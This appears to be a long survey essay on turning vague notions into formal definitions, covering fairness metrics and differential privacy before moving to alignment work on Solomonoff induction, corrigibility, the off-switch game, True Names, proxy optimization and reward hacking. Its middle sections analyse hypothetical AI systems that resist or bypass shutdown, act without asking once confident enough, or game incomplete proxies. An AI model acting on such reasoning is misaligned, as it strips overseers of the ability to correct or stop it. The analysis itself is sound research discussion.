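*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), by Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues, criticizes formal definitions of fairness and describes five "traps" that computer scientists fall into when they isolate software from the society around it. Analyses of COMPAS, for instance, typically include the score and the outcome but leave out the judge. If judges follow high scores for some defendants and overrule them for others, a score that is fair by every measure can still lead to unfair detention. Selbst and colleagues also argue that fairness depends partly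 on procedure and that people legitimately contest what it requires. In 2016, for example, Eric Loomis complained to the Wisconsin Supreme Court that he couldn't challenge the COMPAS score used at his sentencing because the company kept its workings secret. His complaint would have been just as reasonable if the error rates had been equal. The court allowed such scores, with warnings.

The outcome is also a proxy, because ProPublica, like most researchers, could count only recorded new offences. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch 80 per cent of the offenders in one group and 50 per cent in the other. The recorded base rates are then 40 and 25 per cent, and a tool perfectly calibrated to those records will rate the first group as more dangerous.

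Ben Green, in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2022), argues that the theorems look like a dead end only because researchers look only at a single decision. He wants them to ask why the base rates differ, and whether a high score should have such harsh consequences. If courts jailed fewer people before trial, false positives would do less harm, and it would matter less which group had more of them.

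Green is right that a theorem about risk scores doesn't limit what a legislature can do. But his proposal doesn't tell judges what to do in the meantime, and as long as courts use scores, somebody has to choose the cut-off. Defenders of formal work have other replies. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and two colleagues argued in 2018 that discrimination by an algorithm is easier to prove than discrimination by a person, because investigators can examine the algorithm's data and objective and run it again on altered cases. Rediet Abebe and colleagues argued in 2020 that formal work can serve the critics' cause by showing what technology can't fix, and the impossibility theorems are a good example. In 2023 Andrew Bell and colleagues found that the conflict is often milder in practice. If we allow small differences between groups, many models approximately satisfy several measures at once, especially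 when the base rates are close.

The argument has since spread to language models, with little progress toward an agreed definition. Angelina Wang and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that most tests of bias in these models reward treating all groups alike, although the correct answer sometimes depends on the group. They built tests for both cases and found that some methods of reducing bias made models worse at recognizing real differences. In April 2025 a US executive order directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against *disparate impact*, practices that harm one group more than another without intent to discriminate. So whether group differences in outcomes are unfair in themselves was as much a political question as a technical one. As of late 2026, researchers still choose among the same families of measures that ProPublica and Northpointe argued over.

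### Why only privacy got a standard

Privacy and fairness both have impossibility theorems, but the theorems had nearly opposite effects. Dwork showed that no useful database can satisfy Dalenius's definition of privacy, which ruled out the strongest competitor to her own. Anyone who wanted both statistics and a proof of privacy had to accept something weaker, and her definition was easy to work with. By Carnap's standards, it is exact and very fruitful. The theorems about COMPAS did not rule out any of the competing definitions of fairness. A court can have equal error rates or scores that mean the same for everyone, and supporters of each have a reasonable complaint about the other.

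Another advantage of differential privacy is that people who want different amounts of privacy can share the definition and choose different values of $\varepsilon$. No single number does this for fairness. One could publish a weighted mixture of ProPublica's measure and Northpointe's, but the two sides would then argue about the weights, and neither would accept that the other's measure deserved any weight just because the formula included it.

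Turning a disagreement into a choice of number doesn't end it, as the census shows. The 2026 order puts accuracy first and forbids the randomness that every finite value of $\varepsilon$ depends on. It doesn't offer a rival definition of privacy or object that Dwork's leaves out inferences and social norms. Differential privacy is still the standard definition among researchers, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is in the same department as the Census Bureau, published guidance on evaluating it in 2025.

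## Alignment research cites the precedents, 2013 to 2022

Alignment researchers have often cited successful formal theories as a reason to hope that their own vague questions can become exact. An early example is *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering*, a 2013 essay by Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For centuries, he wrote, philosophers wondered how anyone could learn what causes what, and some thought it was impossible without experiments. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed mathematically that observation alone is sometimes enough, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from observations in seconds.

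Cars that won't start are a simple case. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated among cars in general, but they are related among cars that won't start, because if the tank is full, the battery is more likely to be flat. This pattern is consistent with both faults causing the failure, but not with the failure causing both faults, since the faults would then tend to occur together in cars generally.

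Muehlhauser wanted to do the same for "Friendly AI", an older name for aligned AI. The philosophical part was a set of fuzzy wishes, such as that the AI should be benevolent, leave room for moral progress, and stay benevolent while rewriting its own program. He thought researchers had turned a few small pieces of this into mathematics, but warned that people seem to be "much less skilled at turning philosophy into math, without leaving anything out" than at turning mathematics into engineering. He wrote that a mistake in this step could be fatal when someone builds the first self-improving AI. His example of a theory that leaves something out was Solomonoff induction, which some very sophisticated thinkers had called a perfect theory of induction.

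### Solomonoff induction

Carnap's inductive logic failed to derive predictions from logic alone, because someone had to choose a language and a numerical parameter. In 1964 the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff tried using computer programs instead.

Write everything observed so far as a string $x$ of 0s and 1s. Now take a universal Turing machine $U$ and toss a fair coin to choose each digit of its program. The probability that the machine's output begins with $x$ is

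$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-|p|}$$

where $|p|$ is the number of digits in the program $p$, and the sum leaves out programs with unnecessary digits at the end. The probability that the next digit is a 1 is then $M(x1)/M(x)$.

The method keeps every explanation that fits the data and gives simpler ones more weight. Suppose the string so far is 0101010101 and only two programs produce it. One is 20 bits long and prints 01 for ever. The other is 30 bits long and prints 01 five times, then only 1s. The shorter program has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of the longer one, so the next digit is 0 with a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

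Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this works remarkably well. Suppose a source produces digits with probabilities that some program can compute, and the shortest such program has $K$ digits. If we add up the squares of the method's errors in probability over the whole infinite sequence, the expected total is at most

$$\frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K .$$

For a source with a 1,000-digit program, that is about 347. So the expected number of predictions that are off by more than 0.1 is at most about 35,000, however long the sequence goes on. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues from the Church–Turing thesis that the computable sources include essentially any natural environment anyone can conceive of. That stretches the thesis, which was about what a person can calculate with pencil and paper, but scientists usually describe the world with equations a computer can at least approximate.

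The formula leaves out three things that a working theory of induction would need.

$M(x)$ is not computable, because calculating it would require knowing which programs ever print $x$. Some programs run forever without printing $x$, and Turing proved that no general method can identify them. A machine can produce estimates that rise towards $M(x)$, but it cannot determine how close they are. Muehlhauser noted that engineers had implemented approximations only for very limited applications.

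A program's length depends on the machine it runs on. Goodman's "grue" takes many digits to define on an ordinary machine, but someone could design a universal machine with a single short instruction for it. The usual reply is that one machine can imitate another with a translation program of some fixed length $c$, so the two versions of $M(x)$ differ by at most a factor of $2^c$ and their predictions converge as data accumulate. But if $c$ is 1,000 and we have only 99 emeralds, the predictions could still differ widely. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this reply also conflicts with the usual reply about computability, which is to use computable approximations. Those approximations need not converge. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) holds that any starting probabilities express assumptions that nobody can justify absolutely, and that in this sense none are universal.

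*A reasoner that is part of its world.* In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter combined Solomonoff's method with a rule for choosing actions and called the ideal agent AIXI. It considers only worlds whose probabilities a machine can approximate from below, as it can with $M(x)$. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI itself can't be approximated this way, so it doesn't consider worlds that contain a second AIXI. AIXI also assumes that nothing in its environment can alter the way it chooses, which is why *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes it as a Cartesian dualist. A real robot with this assumption might not avoid dropping a brick on its own computer.

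These omissions may be tolerable to someone studying ideal prediction, but they matter much more to someone building an AI, which will run on a real computer that other people can modify or switch off.

### The shutdown problem

Most goals give a capable AI a reason to avoid being switched off. In the words of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, called an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down. They looked for a *utility function*, a numerical score for the AI to maximize, that would make it

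1. shut down when someone presses the shutdown button,
2. not try to prevent anyone from pressing it,
3. not try to get anyone to press it,
4. ensure that any further AIs it builds also obey shutdown commands, and
5. otherwise do its ordinary job.

If the score for shutting down is too low, the AI has a reason to prevent the button from being pressed, and if it is too high, the AI has a reason to get it pressed, perhaps by misbehaving. One proposed solution is to adjust the score after a press so that the AI expects to do equally well whether or not the button is pressed. Soares and colleagues proved that an AI with this adjustment shuts down when told to and won't give up any of its score to change the chance of a press.

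They also found two faults. First, an AI writing software for heavy building machinery won't accept even the smallest inconvenience to make the machines obey a shutdown command, because it expects the same score whether or not anyone presses the button. Second, the AI may cause the button to be pressed when an outcome is bad. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the toss, it expects 5. It can also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The adjustment makes the AI plan as if nothing will ever press the button, and with the arm in place an unpressed button means heads, so the AI expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads any more likely.

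Soares and colleagues concluded that even this simple problem remained "wide-open". But stating their conditions before looking for a formula made it possible to see exactly where the formula failed.

### The off-switch game

A year later Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, took a different approach to the same problem. Their robot wants whatever the human wants, but is unsure what that is. It has thought of an action, such as booking a hotel, and has three options:

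- carry out the action without allowing the human to stop it
- switch itself off
- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth $+10$ to the human with probability 0.6 and $-10$ otherwise. Acting at once is worth $0.6\times 10 - 0.4\times 10 = 2$ on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows what she wants and never errs, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth $0.6\times 10 + 0.4\times 0 = 6$ on average. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, because letting her decide best serves its own objective.

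This holds whatever the numbers are. If the action's value is $U$, waiting for a perfect human is worth the average of $\max(U, 0)$, which is never less than the better of acting and switching off. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The same reasoning shows why free information, which in this game is the human's choice, never hurts an ideal decision-maker.

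Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability $e$. She allows a good action with probability $1-e$ and a bad one with probability $e$, so waiting is worth

$$0.6\,(1-e)\times 10 - 0.4\,e\times 10 = 6 - 10e .$$

Waiting is better than acting only if $e$ is below 0.4. If she chooses by tossing a coin, her choice gives the robot no information. Waiting is then worth 1, and the robot does better to ignore her.

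The more confident the robot is, the fewer errors it will tolerate. If it thinks the action is good with probability $p$, which is at least one half, acting is worth $20p-10$ and waiting is worth $10p-10e$. Waiting is therefore better only when $e < 1-p$:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which the robot acts alone |
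|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

So in this simple version the robot defers only if it thinks the human is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic kind of error, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. The human allows an action worth $U$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-U/\beta}}$$

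where $e$ now stands for the mathematical constant 2.718…, and a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable human. With $\beta = 5$, she errs about 12 per cent of the time when the stakes are 10 points and about 45 per cent of the time when they are 1 point.

A robot probably should ignore the human sometimes. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school, which should not give the child an off switch. Designers also can't simply make a robot extremely unsure of everything. It would defer more, but it would be bad at choosing what to propose, and this would get worse as its options multiplied. In the paper's simulations, the robot was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the evidence justified.

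### What the game leaves out

Soares and colleagues had already objected in 2015 that uncertainty about what people want doesn't solve the problem. Suppose programmers define what people want as the greatest inner satisfaction, and expect to tell the AI if they dislike the results. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would try to find out. But it would resist if the programmers tried to switch it off to stop it from drugging people, because their objections aren't evidence that drugs don't satisfy people. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gave similar examples, in which programmers' errors in specifying the possible goals removed the AI's incentive to obey a shutdown command. The CIRL game assumes that the human's real wishes are among the possibilities the robot considers, and ensuring this is a large part of alignment.

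The human also has to know enough to make a good choice. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, showed that an AI can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human if it knows something she doesn't. In their example, she wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, while only the AI knows whether its code is for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

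| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, its user should refuse on version 1.0, where the average is $-1$, and agree on version 2.0, where it is $+2$. The result is worth $(0+0-1+5)/4 = 1$. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the result is worth $(3-1+0+5)/4 = 1.75$. Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or the AI less, made the AI defer less often, and cases in which limited communication had the same effect. If the human knows everything the AI knows, the AI can always defer, but the human is least likely to know that much when the system is very capable, which is the case people worry about most.

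Other research has questioned how the game models a person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allowed for arbitrary beliefs and other kinds of human error. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, found it odd to model an irrational person as someone who always picks the worse option. In their example, a robot learns how much butter a cook likes in risotto from the cook's choices between different amounts, and the cook may choose at random when two amounts taste nearly the same. They again found that the robot has no reason to leave its off switch alone unless it is uncertain about what the human wants. They also considered people who can't rank some options at all. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that an AI has to model such gaps explicitly,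 because no single precise utility function describes what a person wants.

Neth (2025) gives the most thorough criticism in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. In one example, an assistant called Rob thinks a hotel is worth between $-10$ and $90$ to Alice, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a perfectly reliable Alice first is worth 40.5. If her answer is wrong more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, perhaps because Rob misheard her or she was being polite, Rob does better by booking without asking. Neth points out that Rob could still benefit from *listening* to Alice, as long as it could then ignore her. The theorem about free information therefore supports listening more strongly than obedience.

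That theorem also assumes an agent that maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will revise its beliefs by the rules of probability. Agents that give extra weight to the worst case sometimes prefer not to learn, and following the rules of probability exactly generally takes more computation than any real computer can do. Neth sees a dilemma for attempts to prove that an AI will be beneficial, because strong assumptions lead to interesting theorems that may not apply to real systems, while weak assumptions apply widely but prove little.

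Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged some of these limits in 2016, noting that their game has a single round and that the human is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide for itself. They presented the game as a model from which to draw qualitative lessons. It would be a poor safety guarantee, but it succeeds as a model because it shows exactly how confidence and human error change an AI's reasons to defer.

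### Definitions that withstand optimization

A better definition may still be possible. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in his 2022 essay *Why Agent Foundations?* that some definitions hold up no matter how hard anyone optimizes against them, and he called these "True Names".

Wentworth began with a story about Goodhart's law. Planners reward a Soviet factory for the number of nails it makes, and get huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. They switch to rewarding total weight and get a few huge lumps of steel. An AI trained to produce whatever people label "good" would have a similar problem, because it would optimize for what looks good to them. Wentworth disagreed with the many people who conclude that every definition is an imperfect proxy and will eventually fail. His counterexample was Shannon's mutual information.

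Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking secrets by radio. They might require zero correlation between the secret and the signal. A small example shows why this isn't enough. Let the secret $X$ be $-1$, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be $Y = X^2$:

| Secret $X$ | Signal $Y$ | Product $XY$ |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The correlation is zero because $X$ and $XY$ both average zero. Yet an eavesdropper who receives a 0 knows the secret exactly, and one who receives a 1 knows that it isn't 0. The secret determines the signal, so no uncertainty about $Y$ remains once we know $X$, and the mutual information is

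$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X) = -\left(\tfrac13\log_2\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\log_2\tfrac23\right) - 0 \approx 0.918 \text{ bits.}$$

If the mutual information were zero, the signal would leave every probability unchanged, as with a one-time pad, and would not help even the cleverest eavesdropper.

Wentworth suggested in 2021 that we can recognize a robust definition, before anyone attacks it, by checking whether the reasons for it single it out. Suppose we want a measure of information that is 0 when two quantities are independent and 1 when they are identical. The square of the correlation between $X$ and $Y$ meets both conditions, but so does the square of the correlation between $e^X$ and $e^Y$, and the conditions give no reason to prefer either. Shannon's measure, by contrast, follows from a definite task. It is the average number of binary digits a sender can save, in long messages about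 $X$, if the receiver already knows $Y$.

For alignment, Wentworth wanted True Names for human values, or at least for something that points to them. A competitive market, for example, points to good nails without anyone defining a good nail. Failing that, he thought a True Name for corrigibility might be enough. He believed the search would lead researchers to simpler notions such as goals, optimization and abstraction. He accepted that people sometimes find a solution by accident, since markets produced decent nails long before economists had a theory of markets. But people had also made disastrous mistakes with markets and encryption, and he didn't want to rely on luck with AI.

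### Replies to Wentworth

Several readers objected in the comments on the essay. One pointed out that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. Two fair coins tossed three times each might both come up heads, heads, tails. The coins always agree in that sample, so their mutual information calculated from it is 0.918 bits, although the true figure is zero. The reader added that physical objects never have exactly zero mutual information anyway, because gravity alone links them all.

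Wentworth replied that Goodhart's law concerns proxies that are accurate in familiar cases and wildly wrong in others. If a proxy is never wrong by more than 1 point in any case, choosing whatever scores highest on it loses at most 2 points of real value. He also argued that an engineer can build a device that hardly leaks without being able to measure the leak from an arbitrary device, just as programmers avoid endless loops without solving the halting problem. Another reader suggested a sufficiently thick lead wall. These are good answers for radios, because physics gives us independent reasons to think that lead blocks the signal, but nobody has a comparable reason to think that a definition of human values is accurate to within a point everywhere.

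Another reader noted that a signal can have zero mutual information with a secret and still help to reveal it. Suppose the secret is a bit, the device's electricity use follows a coin toss, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when the two differ. Neither the signal nor the electricity use alone gives any information about the secret, but the two together determine it. The mathematics accounts for this, since the mutual information between the secret and the *pair* is 1 bit. The engineers measured the wrong thing, just as cryptographers left side channels out of their proofs.

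Mutual information can also be too strict, because it counts links that nobody could use. By Shannon's measure, a message sent with public-key encryption isn't secret at all, yet people safely send credit card numbers this way. That is why Goldwasser and Micali's definition limits the attacker's computing power. So even in Wentworth's best example, a definition that is uniquely right for one task can be wrong for another.

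Even if the example were perfect, it would be only one. When asked for more, Wentworth listed temperature, force, mass, probability, causality and other concepts that were once vague intuitions. The list shows that people can make intuitions exact, but few of these definitions have had to withstand someone trying to exploit them. A patient who wants a day off work can hold a thermometer under the hot tap. The reading then misleads a doctor who takes it as a sign of illness, even though the definition of temperature is still sound.

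One reader asked why we should expect True Names to exist at all, and what the True Name of a crab or a ghost would be. Another replied that nearly every concept looks messy until someone finds the right theory. Wentworth made a similar point to a reader who had called human values messy, recalling that he had once wrongly thought biology was inherently messy. He said it would count against his view if many clever people failed to find a definition despite strong incentives. That evidence may already exist for some notions, such as *collective* values, which another reader brought up. Economists such as Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen have proved that no definition of collective values can satisfy several reasonable-looking requirements at once.

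### Growing attached to a formalization

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi worried instead about how formal definitions affect the people who make them. In *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), Shimi disputed Muehlhauser's scheme and argued that the aim is "deconfusion, not formalization". Deconfusion means clearing up a muddled concept, which informal work can sometimes do better than mathematics.

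Shimi had come from theoretical computer science and knew the temptation. A researcher who finds informal arguments flimsy hurries to write down a definition, enjoys proving things again, and gradually forgets to check whether the definition still matches the original idea. Shimi had done this with a definition of what it means for a system to pursue goals. Wentworth pointed out the mistake, and their discussion led to his 2021 argument about uniqueness. Shimi still wanted researchers to use formal definitions, but to keep returning to the intuitions and uses that had motivated them. The advice was mainly for mathematicians, and Shimi thought philosophers might need the opposite.

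Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that Muehlhauser had never proposed turning all of philosophy into mathematics, and that Pearl's work on causation was an example of deconfusion. Shimi agreed that it was, but noted that another MIRI researcher, Scott Garrabrant, had since questioned some of Pearl's assumptions. So even Muehlhauser's main success story was less finished than it had seemed in 2013. Bensinger also said that MIRI had begun to diversify away from its foundational work, largely because it now thought there might not be time to finish that work. Pearl's theory came after centuries of philosophical work on causation, and AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

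### The missing failures

Muehlhauser and Wentworth mostly chose their precedents from theories that succeeded, which risks *survivorship bias*, the error of judging a method only by the cases where it worked. Muehlhauser did discuss the gaps in Solomonoff induction, but only after presenting it as a piece of philosophy that had become mathematics.

To show that Goodhart's law isn't inevitable, Wentworth needed just one definition that withstands optimization, and it doesn't matter how he found it. But a list of successes alone doesn't show whether researchers should expect to find such a definition for human values, because it leaves out the failures. If there had been 100 serious attempts to make vague notions exact, someone who looked only for successes could list ten whether 10 or 90 of the attempts had succeeded.

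The successes look even better in hindsight. People now learn about temperature at school, from thermometers, so the exact concept has partly replaced the informal one and therefore seems to match it. A fairer test would compare the exact concept with what people meant by "heat" before thermometers.

A fair sample would include attempts that failed and attempts that only partly worked. Carnap's inductive logic belongs in it, as do the rival definitions of fairness, Weaver's hoped-for theory of meaning and the search for an exact test of whether two algorithms are the same. But adding famous failures to a list of famous successes isn't enough, because most failed definitions are probably obscure. Someone would have to draw the sample without knowing how each attempt turned out, perhaps as follows:

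1. Choose some journals and a period, say 1930 to 1980, and list every article that proposes an exact definition of a named informal notion.
2. Pick 100 of these articles at random.
3. Record what each author wanted the definition for, and what people at the time meant by the informal notion, using only texts from before the definition caught on.
4. Have several judges decide independently whether the definition served its purpose, whether other people built on it, and what became of the part it left out.

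If 8 of the 100 definitions served their purpose, the true rate would probably be between 4 and 15 per cent. That range would be a little too high, because journals reject many bad ideas and researchers abandon others before writing them up. Some of these ideas would appear in conference programmes and grant applications.

The overall rate might still mislead alignment researchers, because nobody would have tried to exploit most of the definitions in such a sample. Cases from fields such as encryption, tax law and school league tables are more relevant, because someone had a lot to gain by satisfying the definition while defeating its purpose. A random hundred might include only a few of these cases, so it would be better to sample those fields separately.

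## What happens when an incomplete definition is optimized: results from 2020 to 2026

A sample of historical cases would show how often definitions fail when people exploit them, and a mathematical model can help explain why. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021; first presented in 2020) models an AI whose goal leaves out some of what its designer cares about. The paper begins with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and starved because that included his food.

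In their model, $n$ numbers describe the world, one for each feature that people care about. *True utility* depends on all $n$ features and rises with each of them. *Proxy utility*, which the AI maximizes, depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, and raising any feature uses more of them. Each feature also has a lowest possible value.

One of their examples is a website that recommends articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Each of these gets a score, and true utility is the sum of the four scores. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the scores can't add up to more than 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

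Suppose the site starts with a score of 2 for each measured feature (revenue and engagement) and 6 for each unmeasured one (diversity and well-being), for a total of 16. No score can go below zero. As the algorithm raises revenue and engagement, the total can at first rise to 20, with all four scores at 5. But the proxy can still increase until revenue and engagement are both about 7.1 and diversity and well-being are both zero, which brings the total down to about 14.1, lower than at the start.

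### Why the omitted features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens in general. If the AI settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible value there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose the AI has reached the highest proxy utility it can afford, and an omitted feature, say diversity, is still above its minimum.
2. Lower diversity slightly. The proxy doesn't depend on diversity, so it stays the same.
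3. The cost goes down, because every feature costs something. Some resources are now free.
4. Spend them on a small increase in a measured feature, such as revenue.
5. The new state is affordable and has higher proxy utility, so the AI had not reached the maximum after all. This contradicts the first step.

The proof holds for any method of optimization, and it doesn't require the AI to be hostile to diversity. It assumes that diversity uses resources that could go to revenue instead, because otherwise reducing diversity wouldn't free any resources.

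True utility doesn't appear in the proof, so the theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad. Showing that would require a further assumption about what people value, and researchers have disagreed about which one to make.

### Neth's correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed a condition called Compactness. Roughly, it requires that pushing any feature far enough up or down eventually exceeds the available resources or brings true utility below any given level. They proved that if this condition holds and an omitted feature can fall far enough, optimizing an incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility below any given level.

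Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argued in 2026 that Compactness is too weak in one way and too strong in another. In his example, people care about happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True utility is $x + y$, neither feature can go below zero, and the limit on resources is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20 .$$

The best affordable state has $x = y = \log_2 10 \approx 3.32$, with a true utility of 6.64. But beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is $x$ alone. By the theorem, the optimizer ends with $y = 0$. That leaves $2^x = 19$, so $x$ is about 4.25, and so is true utility. The model doesn't fix the route, but one possible route from $(3, 3)$ is:

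| Stage | Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spend the unused resources on happiness | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| Give up some beauty for more happiness | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Give up more | 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| Give up the rest | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

True utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If the world starts at $(2, 2)$, true utility begins at 4 and can climb to 6 at $(4, 2)$ before it drops to 4.25, so the world still ends slightly better than it began. Compactness holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether optimizing the proxy does harm. Here the lower limit on beauty prevents a much larger loss. If beauty could go down to $-10$, the optimizer would give up another 10 points of beauty to gain 0.07 points of happiness, and true utility would be about $-5.7$.

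Compactness is too strong because it excludes every true utility function that has a limit on how bad things can get. Neth rescales true utility to $1/(1+e^{-(x+y)})$, which is always between 0 and 1. The rescaled function ranks all states in the same order, and the optimizer ends in the same place, but Compactness no longer holds.

Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in every affordable state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum.
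- *Actual Balance*: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present.

Given the theorem, Minimal Balance implies that maximizing the proxy can't lead to the best state, and Actual Balance implies that it leads to a state worse than the starting one. In the example, Minimal Balance holds from either starting point because the best state includes beauty. Actual Balance holds at $(3, 3)$, because no feasible state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails at $(2, 2)$.

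Actual Balance nearly assumes the theorem's conclusion, because the theorem already shows that beauty will disappear and the condition adds only that this would be worse than the present. But it is an improvement, because people can judge it without advanced mathematics, by asking whether the proxy leaves out something whose complete loss no gain elsewhere could make up for. Neth gives the example of a university department that counts publications. It might benefit from publishing more papers that are each slightly less significant, but no number of papers would compensate for having none that matter. Actual Balance also depends only on how states rank, so someone who doubts that value can be measured numerically can still accept it.

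All of these results describe the end state of optimization, not how long it takes to get there, and outcomes may improve for a long time first. The model also leaves out uncertainty, rival agents and events unrelated to the AI.

### Possible remedies

Neth argues that an AI could obey all the axioms of decision theory and still kill everyone. One such axiom is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Decision theorists have proved that anyone whose preferences obey the axioms acts as if maximizing *some* utility function. Neth is replying to the idea that, given this result, an AI might only need to obey the axioms, and we could avoid writing down a utility function.

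Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that if the AI holds the omitted features constant, gains on a suitable proxy are also gains in true utility. From $(3, 3)$, for instance, happiness would rise to 3.58 and stop. Another idea is to keep changing the proxy. They proved that the world converges on the best state if people keep updating the proxy to include the features where extra resources currently do the most good and those where they do the least. The AI then shifts resources to where they do more good. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every feature and how much each matters, and people who could do that would hardly need a proxy. Using several proxies at once helps, but they may all omit the same thing.

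Neth's third remedy, "chill optimization", is to build the best proxy available, optimize it, and stop when things start to get worse. In the example, the best place to stop is the second row of the table. People would only have to know whether true utility is rising or falling, but even that can be hard, because the damage may come late or a natural disaster may lower true utility while the proxy is still helping. The AI must also let people switch it off, which the off-switch game doesn't guarantee. Still, this seems the most practical of the three remedies, since governments already abandon policies that are visibly making things worse.

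Finding out true utility is sometimes worth the resources it takes. In the example, maximizing happiness gives 2.39 less utility than the best state, so measuring beauty is the better choice if it takes resources worth less than that.

### Proxies that leave no feature out

The theorem suggests fixing the problem by giving the AI a goal that includes every feature. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* examines whether this is enough. In its scenario, researchers test how closely an AI's values match human values, deploy the AI if it passes, and let it optimize with unlimited power. A proxy is *catastrophic* if optimizing it this way drives the world to the worst possible state by human standards.

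The simplest version has a finite number of states, and the test guarantees that the AI's values differ from people's in no more than a certain share of them. In the example, an AI controls two switches at a railway junction:

| Setting | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

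The AI agrees with people about three of the four settings and causes a crash. If people consider no state perfect, a test that allows even one disagreement can pass a catastrophic proxy. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and a mistake about one of them is enough. If people consider some states perfect, the test can be less strict, because a catastrophic AI must undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst state.

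The result is worse with continuously many states, because some catastrophic proxy passes the test no matter how small the permitted disagreement is. The proxy can match human values almost everywhere but have a very narrow spike at the worst state. The test will probably miss this spike, but an unlimited optimizer will find it.

In the third version, the AI cares about every feature people care about but may weigh them differently. The worst outcome then depends on the *frontier*, the states in which nobody can raise one feature without lowering another. If any frontier state is bad, some proxy of this kind leads to it. In Neth's example, a proxy that weights happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty leads to zero beauty, as if it had left beauty out. A proxy that weights happiness only twice as heavily leads to happiness of 3.74 and beauty of 2.74, for a total of 6.47, close to the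 best possible 6.64.

So wrong weights can do very little harm or a great deal. The theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist but, as the paper acknowledges, not how likely training is to produce one. They are a good reason to distrust a safety guarantee that rests only on testing, but much weaker evidence that disaster is probable.

The paper favours designs that limit optimization, such as the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring share of its options. Suppose an AI ranks 10,000 equally ordinary options, and the top one is a disaster that the proxy overvalues. A maximizer always chooses it, while a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 per cent chooses it one time in a hundred. But when the ranking is right, the quantilizer usually misses the best option.

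### Proxies that match ordinary behaviour

People usually choose a proxy because it correlates with what they want under normal conditions. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) built their definition of reward hacking on this in *Correlated Proxies*. A proxy counts as reasonable if its correlation $r$ with the true goal is positive under a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving. Reward hacking occurs if optimizing the proxy leads to a lower score on the true goal than the base policy gets.

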